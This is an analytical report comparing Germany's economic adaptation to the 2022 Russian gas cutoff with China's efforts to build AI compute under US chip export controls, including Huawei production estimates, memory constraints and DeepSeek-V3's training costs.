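Russia reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity in June 2022, then to 20 percent, and stopped it on 31 August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its average consumption in the same months of 2019–2021. Other suppliers replaced 33 percentage points of this. Germans also used 20 percent less gas, which left an extra 10 percent for storage. *German industrial gas* (Seeliger 2023) confirms that Germany never ran short of gas.

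Almost half of the replacement gas came from Norway. Most of the rest was liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrived by tanker, mostly at terminals in neighboring countries. Germany approved its own terminals in May 2022, but the first did not open until 17 December, so they added only about 3 percentage points that winter.

Hamilton points out that Germany lost less gas than its import figures suggested, because it had been passing much of its Russian gas on to other countries. Its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic meters, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Neighboring countries had to use less gas too, and consumption in the European Union fell by 18 percent. A forecaster who treated all the missing Russian gas as a German shortage would have overestimated the cut, whatever value they assumed for σ.

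German industry used 26 percent less gas, and households and small businesses used 17 percent less. Households turned down their heating and sealed drafty doors. Some manufacturers changed fuels. The Veltins brewery could switch its boilers from gas to oil within hours, and the sugar company Nordzucker said it had converted more than 80 percent of its German capacity back to oil. The screw manufacturer Würth expected to need up to a year to convert some of its ovens to electricity. These examples come from company statements, and some describe plans, so they are better evidence of what was possible than of how much gas each firm saved.

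Power stations cut their gas use by only 2 percent, although they had been expected to save a lot of gas by burning more coal. Repairs to French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydroelectric output had left Europe short of electricity. In a second forecast that August, Bachmann and several colleagues had predicted a 45 percent reduction, so they overestimated one of the substitutions that had looked easiest.

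### Production and GDP

German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, despite falling by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stagnated through the first three quarters of 2023. It might have grown faster with Russian gas, so these figures don't measure the loss from the cutoff. But a 12 percent loss would mean that GDP would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent, which is not believable. The data are consistent with a loss of 1 to 3 percent but don't narrow that range.

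The feared chain reaction did not occur. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper fell by almost 20 percent, while the rest of industry produced only slightly less. These energy-intensive industries made up 16.4 percent of industrial production, so their decline reduced total industrial production by about 3.3 percent. Manufacturing accounts for roughly a quarter of the German economy, so the direct loss was about 0.8 percent of GDP.

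### Why an economy can substitute more than a plant

The managers who said they could not replace gas were often right about their own plants. Ammonia plants, for example, use gas as a raw material as well as a fuel. But the economy as a whole can use less gas even if no individual plant can replace it.

An invented country uses 100 units of gas and produces output worth 1,000. Its ammonia plant uses 20 units of gas and contributes 5 to output, while all other firms use 80 units and contribute 995. Every plant uses its inputs in fixed proportions. The country now loses 20 units of gas.

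If every plant takes an equal cut, output falls by 20 percent, to 800. If the ammonia plant closes instead, the other firms can keep all their gas. Fertilizer makers import ammonia at the old price, and output falls by only 0.5 percent, to 995. The table's formula gives a σ of about 0.13 for this case, although σ is zero in every plant.

When gas prices are high, the ammonia plant is the first that can no longer cover its costs, so it shuts down without any government order. The fertilizer makers can keep running on imported ammonia, though the country pays more if that ammonia is expensive. If no foreign supplier will sell to them, the fertilizer makers have to stop too, and the shortage spreads as the industry leaders feared.

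In 2022, BASF drastically reduced ammonia production at its main site in Ludwigshafen, made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, and bought ammonia from other countries. In a preliminary analysis, *European industry responds to high energy prices*, Stiewe, Ruhnau and Hirth (2022) found that imported ammonia had kept German fertilizer production remarkably stable. Moll and colleagues later reported that production of fertilizers and nitrogen compounds fell sharply in 2022. That category includes ammonia itself, so the two findings may be compatible.

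Closing ammonia plants alone could not have saved enough gas. According to the news site Rappler, these plants normally use about 4.5 percent of German industry's gas. Closing them all would thus have saved about 17 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of the 98 that industry cut. But the same approach works for many other goods. Moll and colleagues cite Mertens and Müller's finding that about 300 products account for 90 percent of industrial gas use and that companies trade them heavily on world markets.

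BASF's managers knew about some of these possibilities when Brudermüller gave his warning. On 29 April, less than a month later, they told investors that the company could halve its gas use without stopping production. Hassan suggests that forecasters study investor calls, because executives who exaggerate a threat in public often give investors a more balanced account.

### Whether Germany was lucky

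Critics of the optimistic forecast object that it concerned a spring cutoff, while Germany kept receiving Russian gas until the end of August and used it to fill its storage. Moll and colleagues tested this objection by subtracting those deliveries. Germany received about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August, two thirds of it in April and May. It ended the winter with about 160 TWh in storage, so without those deliveries it would still have had about 60 TWh, or a quarter of its storage capacity.

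An April cutoff would also have given firms the summer to adapt before winter, when Germans use about three times as much gas as in summer. But the calculation shows only that the gas would have lasted. Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier cutoff would probably have raised prices sooner or by more, and so cost the economy more.

They also reject the idea that a mild winter saved Germany. That winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the 3.0°C average of the previous four. For 2022 as a whole, they attribute only 18 of the 142 TWh saved to warmer weather, after allowing for the long-term warming trend.

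But a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to consumption, enough to use up the 60 TWh left after an April cutoff unless Germans had saved more gas or found more imports. Germany had enough gas to withstand either an earlier cutoff or a much colder year, but perhaps not both.

Germany also had bad luck. Besides the electricity shortage, a fire closed the Freeport LNG plant in Texas from June 2022 to February 2023, removing more than 100 TWh of possible supply from the world market. Weak Asian demand for LNG helped Europe, though high prices may have caused some of that weakness.

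### Who paid

The German state helped the economy absorb the shock by spending heavily to protect households and firms. Its main subsidy was designed to leave people a reason to save gas. For a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a price rise from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the annual bill from 500 to 2,500 euros. The state would credit the household with the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 percent of its past use, or 1,040 euros. The household would receive that amount even if it used less gas, so each kilowatt-hour it saved would still cut its bill by 25 cents.

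Subsidies can keep consumers spending, although they do not replace the missing gas. They moved part of the cost to the public budget, so current GDP does not reflect it. Bachmann and colleagues had assumed that the government and the central bank would support demand, so the subsidies do not contradict their forecast. Hamilton thinks they were wrong to assume this, because high inflation ruled out further stimulus in 2022. He also notes that their simple formula holds labor and capital constant, which excludes an ordinary recession by assumption.

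Real wages fell sharply, and GDP is a poor measure of that loss. A country that pays more for its imports may produce as much as before but be able to buy less with it. Gas imports rose from about 1 percent of German national spending to about 4 percent at the peak. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also estimated the loss in national spending, which makes the cost look greater than the small decline in GDP does. The fall in real wages, however, overstates the effect of the 2022 cutoff, because inflation had other causes too. Gas prices had already risen from under €20 to almost €150 per megawatt-hour during 2021, when Russia was withholding part of its usual deliveries.

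### Lasting damage to energy-intensive industry

Importing ammonia protected fertilizer makers but hurt European ammonia producers. In 2023, Argus Media reported that BASF planned to close one of its ammonia plants permanently. Yara, Europe's largest producer, had curtailed 58 percent of its European capacity and intended to import ammonia where possible.

Some of the industry recovered for a time. According to S&P Global's *European ammonia production costs exceed imports as gas prices surge* (2026), a tonne of ammonia cost about $697 to make in Europe on 3 March 2026 and $690 to import. This was the first time imports had been cheaper since June 2025, so the surviving plants had been competitive for most of a year. Their costs then rose by more than $250 a tonne in under a week as war began in the Middle East, and fertilizer producers cut output again.

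Europe has also become more dependent on gas from the United States, which provided 41 percent of the EU's LNG imports in the first months of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

Ammonia is only one product, and its price is weak evidence of how much energy-intensive industry Germany has permanently lost. The stagnation of the whole economy is also an unreliable measure of that loss. Hamilton dates the stagnation to 2019, well before the invasion, though he counts disrupted energy supplies among its causes.

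### Differences from a technical race

After Russia stopped selling gas to Germany, Germany could still buy it from Norway and the United States. Companies trade gas worldwide, at least where pipelines and terminals allow, so Germany could outbid other buyers. Offering a high price helps a buyer much less if the denying states control every supplier. German fertilizer makers could also buy ammonia abroad instead of making it from gas. The Soviet Union had no similar option when it wanted an atomic bomb, because no one would have sold it one.

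Gas was also a small part of German spending, which limited the loss. An input can make up a much larger share of a specialized program's cost.

The German forecasts predicted a year's output, not the date of a technical achievement. An economy can lose its ammonia plants and still produce almost as much as before, because most of its output depends little on ammonia. But a weapons program that loses an essential step may produce nothing until it finds a substitute, and a 3 percent loss of GDP doesn't indicate how long that would take.

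## Chips for AI in China under export controls

China has fewer potential sellers of advanced AI chips than Germany had of gas, since a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries make the best chips, as well as most of the memory they use and the machines needed to produce them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds and of the tools for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, modified its products to stay under the limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. China had already lost access to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, a crucial chipmaking tool. In July 2019, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, American officials persuaded the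 Dutch government to cancel a license for exporting it to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls do not by themselves stop a firm from renting compute in another country or linking many weaker chips together.

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of the calculation rate of Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022. This measure adjusts for differences in chips' calculation rates, but not for differences in memory, networking or software.

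### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In 2025 American officials estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave a far higher forecast of about 805,000 Ascend chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, now puts the 2025 total at 800,000, four times the officials' upper estimate.

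Much of the difference came from Huawei's stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of the controls. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for over 1.4 million chips. The officials may have counted only what Chinese factories could make.

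In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that memory would limit production in 2026. They expected Chinese firms to make about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and wrote that Huawei's production would fall without foreign memory. A year after this forecast, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's production would nearly double, to 1.5 million chips. The first three columns below give Epoch AI's estimates, and the last converts them using its rate for each chip.

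| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The forecast of Chinese HBM was close, as it now supports about 240,000 chips, though with less memory in each. But even excluding the chips with foreign memory, 990,000 remain, equivalent to about half a million H100s. The forecast of 300,000 910Cs implied about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues also gave a looser limit of 1 million chips, and 990,000 is just under it.

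They had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei found a use for it by designing different chips for different stages of a model's work. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its stored weights for each piece, which requires fast memory. Huawei used the slower memory in the 950PR, which it designed for prompts, and saved the scarce HBM for the 950DT, much as German designers had saved ball bearings for machines that could not run on plain bearings.

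The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also underestimated Huawei. It forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to a 2026 statement by Feith published by the Hudson Institute. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production is equivalent to about 350,000 B300s if the chips are compared on 8-bit calculations, or about 180,000 on 4-bit calculations, where the B300 has a larger advantage.

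The Institute for Progress's broader forecasts of shortage have held up well. It expected Huawei's output to fall well short of Chinese demand, and the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. In June 2026, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted an industry analyst who said demand in China still exceeded supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 26 times as much compute as Huawei this year, 23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000. That ratio is within the institute's range, although it compares two companies rather than two countries.

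### Repeated exposures on older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then etch the pattern into the layer below. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and can print parallel lines about 80 nanometers apart in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

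A factory that has only DUV machines can still make lines 40 nanometers apart. It can print every second line, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometers and print the rest. Or it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and dissolve the line, which leaves two narrow walls. Doing this twice turns one line into four, and further exposures then cut the lines to the right shapes. Engineers call these methods multipatterning.

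Suppose a chip has 20 layers that an EUV machine could print in one exposure each, while a DUV machine needs three. Each wafer must then pass through the machines 60 times instead of 20, so a factory whose output is limited by those machines finishes only a third as many wafers. Every pass also adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. If each of the 40 extra passes spoils 1 percent of the chips, about a third of the chips are lost.

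The yield, or share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, the yield for an 800 mm² die would be only 12 percent.

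This helps explain the design of the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 mm². At the defect density in the example, that change raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent and doubles the usable silicon from each wafer. The smaller dies hold fewer circuits, so Huawei gave up some performance per chip to get more chips.

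Multipatterning has kept SMIC in the race but well behind. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a process comparable to 5 nanometers before 2030. (Such names label generations of technology and do not measure any part of the chip.)

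DUV machines are less scarce than EUV ones. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could still sell China a model capable of 7-nanometer production. Chinese firms also bought tools years ahead of need. CSIS reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought.

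Huawei plans to increase density further by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Most of the bonding tools this requires are outside the export controls. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. That gain may not carry over to AI chips, which are larger and give off hundreds of watts of heat. Huawei's roadmap has no Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding before 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process.

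### Stockpiles, smuggling, licensed sales and rented compute

China built up its largest stockpile of memory just before the HBM controls took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement on 2 December 2024 and its enforcement. Those 7 million were enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

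Smugglers have also supplied finished chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court documents and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which supports the low end of the range, and anything above that is inferred. The figures for smuggled memory are even less certain. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

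Licensed sales have added much less to China's AI compute in 2026 than many people expected. Since January the American government has considered applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, which is better than the H100 but a generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's main line in 2025. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, sellers must show that American buyers will not face shortages, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. Some forecasters thought H200s would make up most of the compute China acquired this year. But Beijing steered its companies toward Chinese chips, and Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports.

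Chinese chipmakers are replacing Nvidia's chips in China but have not yet made up for all of them. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese firms to take nearly 90 percent of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025. In December 2025 it had forecast about 50 percent. But it expects their shipments to grow by only about 83 percent. Since their share would double while their shipments less than doubled, the forecast implies that the whole market will shrink by about 8 percent. Many of the replacements are also weaker, which shipment counts don't reflect.

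Chinese engineers can rent chips in foreign data centers and use them over the internet, so the chips never have to cross the border. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese users have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents this year, 1 million of them abroad. The institute expects 2.8 million of 8.8 million to be abroad by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also puts the rented share at roughly a fifth, but says it rises to a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters.

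ChinaTalk reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require exporters to get a license to supply any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The newsletter doubts that the department will enforce the rule. If the department does, the forecast of 2.8 million for 2027 will be far too high.

These totals are uncertain. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur project that China will have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figure refers to calculations with 16-bit numbers, as such Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress total without rented chips is 3.6 million. Unofficially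 imported chips and different ways of counting old chips might each explain part of the difference.

### Replacing strong chips with many weaker ones

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. It is usually compared with Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Most figures in the table are single-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips, and they come from Epoch AI and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The NVL72's memory is derived from Nvidia's specifications, and the power figures are outside estimates from 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

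| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (Blackwell) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Calculation rate, 16-bit | about 290 petaflops | about 180 petaflops | 1.6 |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 to 21 terabytes | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second | 2.1 |
| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts | 3.9 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix is better than Nvidia's NVL72 on everything except electricity use and the number of chips it needs, but its lead in computing speed depends on how many bits are used for each number. The NVL72's Blackwell chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while Huawei's 910C has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. At 8 bits, the NVL72 therefore reaches about 360 petaflops, while CloudMatrix stays at 290. The newer version of the NVL72 reaches 972 petaflops with 4-bit numbers.

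The newest systems are the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950s, and an NVL72 with Rubin chips. Epoch AI lists the Atlas 950 for the last quarter of 2026, though Huawei says customers are already using it on a large scale. The table below uses the 950DT, which handles 4-bit numbers.

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | NVL72 (Rubin) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 | 114 |
| Calculation rate, 4-bit | about 16 exaflops | about 2.5 exaflops | 6.5 |
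| Memory | 790 to 1,180 terabytes | about 21 terabytes | 38 to 57 |
| Memory bandwidth | 33,000 terabytes per second | 1,600 terabytes per second | 21 |
| Power | at least 4,900 kilowatts | about 200 kilowatts | at least 20 |

The power figure for the Atlas 950 covers only the processor cards, not networking or cooling. It assumes 600 watts per card, the figure that CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026) gives for the 950PR. Six or seven Rubin racks, with about 470 chips, would match the whole SuperPoD's calculation rate and draw around 1,300 kilowatts. It takes 17 or 18 Ascend 950s to replace a Rubin chip, up from the three or four 910Cs needed to replace a Blackwell chip.

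Even this may overstate Huawei's performance, because Epoch AI uses the 2 petaflops on Huawei's roadmap. CNews reports that the card Huawei launched in March reaches 1.56 petaflops with 4-bit numbers.

#### The cost in chips and electricity

Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents and a Blackwell chip at about 2.5. An NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips, is thus equivalent to about 180 H100s, and replacing it would take about 237 910Cs. At CloudMatrix's consumption of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, those 910Cs would draw about 350 kilowatts, 2.4 times as much as the NVL72.

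But that holds only if both systems keep their chips equally busy. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, and adding chips can leave more of them waiting. The table shows what happens if the 910Cs achieve a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's chips do.

| Efficiency relative to the NVL72 | 910Cs needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 237 | 350 kilowatts |
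| 80% | 296 | 430 kilowatts |
| 62% | 382 | 560 kilowatts |
| 50% | 474 | 690 kilowatts |

For work that uses 16-bit numbers, a full CloudMatrix matches the NVL72 at a relative efficiency of about 62 percent. The network alone need not reduce its relative efficiency below that level. Each CloudMatrix chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other chip, which is less than the 900 of an NVL72 chip but more in proportion to how fast each chip calculates.

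The software is a bigger problem. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek has since optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascends. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so V4 does not show that Huawei has solved the training problem.

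The waiting time can also set a limit that adding chips cannot overcome. Suppose Nvidia's system finishes a job in an hour, spending 54 minutes on calculation and 6 on exchanging data. If the weaker cluster also needs 6 minutes for the exchange, it needs 3.3 chips for each of Nvidia's to finish in the same hour. If the exchange takes 18 minutes, the cluster has only 42 left for calculation and needs 4.2 chips. If the exchange takes 42 minutes, the cluster needs almost 10, and if it takes 60, no number of chips is enough. In practice, engineers can overlap some of the exchange with the calculation, which raises the limit but does not remove it.

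That danger is greater for the Atlas 950 than for CloudMatrix. Its 8,192 chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so Huawei arranges them in racks of 64 and pods of 1,024. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The system is well suited to models that divide their work into many separate parts that need to exchange only short messages. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how the system performs on other work.

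Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate that its four AI buildings can power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the buildings were already running, with about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (the 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000). If the buildings are equal in size, that is about 1.9 kilowatts of capacity per Ascend, somewhat above CloudMatrix's 1.5, as expected for a site with some spare capacity.

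Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the United States, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Matching it with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 1.6 million Ascends and 3 gigawatts of power. China could probably supply the electricity, but that many Ascends is slightly more than Huawei's entire production for 2026.

### Memory as the current limit

Huawei cannot make up for weak chips simply by ordering more of them, because each one needs processed wafers and memory, which are in limited supply. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, so matching Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, or 91 million dies.

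A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², and at a yield of 35 percent, about 50 of them work. The 91 million dies would take 1.8 million wafers, or 150,000 a month. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories may reach 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for all processes of 22 nanometers and below. Huawei would need about three times that capacity, even if it made nothing else.

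The memory gap is far larger. Chinese HBM is enough for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026, at 96 gigabytes each, and 45 million is about 190 times that number. Huawei could use slower memory in some of them, as it does in the 950PR, but each 950PR it adds needs other chips to generate the answers.

Memory therefore now limits production. The main Chinese maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and other Chinese chip designers compete for its output. Since late 2024 those designers have increasingly turned to grey-market HBM, which often costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*.

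China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it estimated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit calculation per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the figure is about 6.3. If HBM is hard to replace in the short run, one would expect spending on it to rise as it becomes scarcer. But the price of the 950PR, which uses no HBM, has also risen by about a third this year, so strong demand for AI chips in general must explain part of the 950DT's increase.

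Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This estimate excludes chips with slower memory. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The main limit on Huawei should then shift from memory to the chips themselves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total compute of almost 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. A forecaster who still treated HBM as the only limit would overestimate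 how much extra memory will help Huawei.

Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is more than thirteen times Huawei's output in 2026, but less than Nvidia's in 2026.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters argue that the controls have limited how many AI chips China can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that if Chinese factories could have paired all their advanced dies with HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or access to TSMC, which suggests that it too regarded memory as the tightest constraint.

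Critics think such estimates overstate a temporary advantage. In *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024), Ansgar Baums argues that policymakers based policy on the idea of chokepoints without defining or testing it. He writes that chip engineers usually have more than one way to reach a goal, and that restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy from local suppliers they used to ignore. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) likewise finds little evidence that controls keep a performance gap open for long, although it cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 percent in 2027.

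Events since then support Baums on adaptation. Huawei has changed its dies, memory and networks to suit what it can get, and Chinese developers now write software for its chips. But CSIS disputes that the controls are driving China toward self-sufficiency. China set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools in 2015, before the modern controls began, and it advanced fastest in industries such as solar cells, where the United States applied none. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew quickly before 2022 and somewhat less quickly afterward. CSIS also says that the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology in 2019, when it faced no significant controls. Fear of future controls was enough to prompt that work, so lifting existing controls would probably not end the push for self-sufficiency.

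For 2026, Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million 910Cs equals 3.8 million H100-equivalents, and their forecast under the memory ceiling equals about 0.23 million. Epoch AI estimates actual production at 0.88 million. These estimates suggest that stockpiles, smuggling and slower memory recovered roughly 0.65 million of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the ceiling would have removed, or 18 percent. A forecast based on Chinese HBM alone would have been too low by a factor of almost four, but most of the loss remained.

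The 18 percent figure depends heavily on how many chips Huawei could have made without the controls. The 5 million figure assumes that Huawei would have taken all of China's most advanced capacity. If it would have made only 2 million 910Cs, the workarounds recovered about half of the loss. They will also be harder to sustain, since about 40 percent of Huawei's 2026 compute comes from chips with foreign memory.

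The gap between China's output and Nvidia's does not measure the delay caused by export controls, because China would not have matched Nvidia in 2026 even without them. How long the controls delay China depends on its goal, as it did with Soviet uranium. Chinese users already have access to about four times as much compute as Colossus 2, though it is spread over many owners and sites. If one developer can gather enough of it, that could be sufficient to train an advanced model. Training many such models at once, testing new ideas and serving hundreds of millions of users takes far more compute, and the chip shortage should last longer for those uses. In April 2026 Chan told a House committee that limited compute is one reason China's AI industry concentrates on efficiency and practical applications.

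## Building AI models with less compute

A developer that cannot get enough chips can look for ways to need fewer. It can hire more researchers, find better training methods, use more or better data, or copy what another model has learned. How much compute this saves depends on whether the developer wants to match an existing model, find the next improvement, or serve a finished model to many users.

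### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

The best-known cheap training run produced V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company describes the model as comparable in performance to leading American models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Meta had used about eight times as many chips for its Llama 3 405B model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The table gives DeepSeek's own accounts.

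| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (learning to follow instructions and reason) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total equals about 57 days on the whole cluster. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries.

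The missing experiments probably used far more compute than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. If V3's final run was also a tenth of the total, DeepSeek used about 28 million chip-hours, worth $56 million at the same price. Some of those experiments would have helped later models too, so only part of their cost should count toward V3.

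A developer who already had the recipe would therefore need to spend roughly $5.6 million to repeat the run. That figure is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs to work out such a recipe.

### How DeepSeek saved compute and bandwidth

V3 is a sparse model of a type called a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. In most layers, a small router sends each token to 8 of 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and a separate expert processes every token.

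A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for every parameter in use. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training would have taken 18 times as many if every token had used all 671 billion parameters. The real saving is less than 18-fold, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token can reach the same performance with fewer of them.

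DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, and if many numbers share one scale, a single unusually large one stretches it so far that the small ones round to almost zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale.

The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2 percent in one test. The engineers worked around this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 numbers. In trials on two smaller models, the training error then stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

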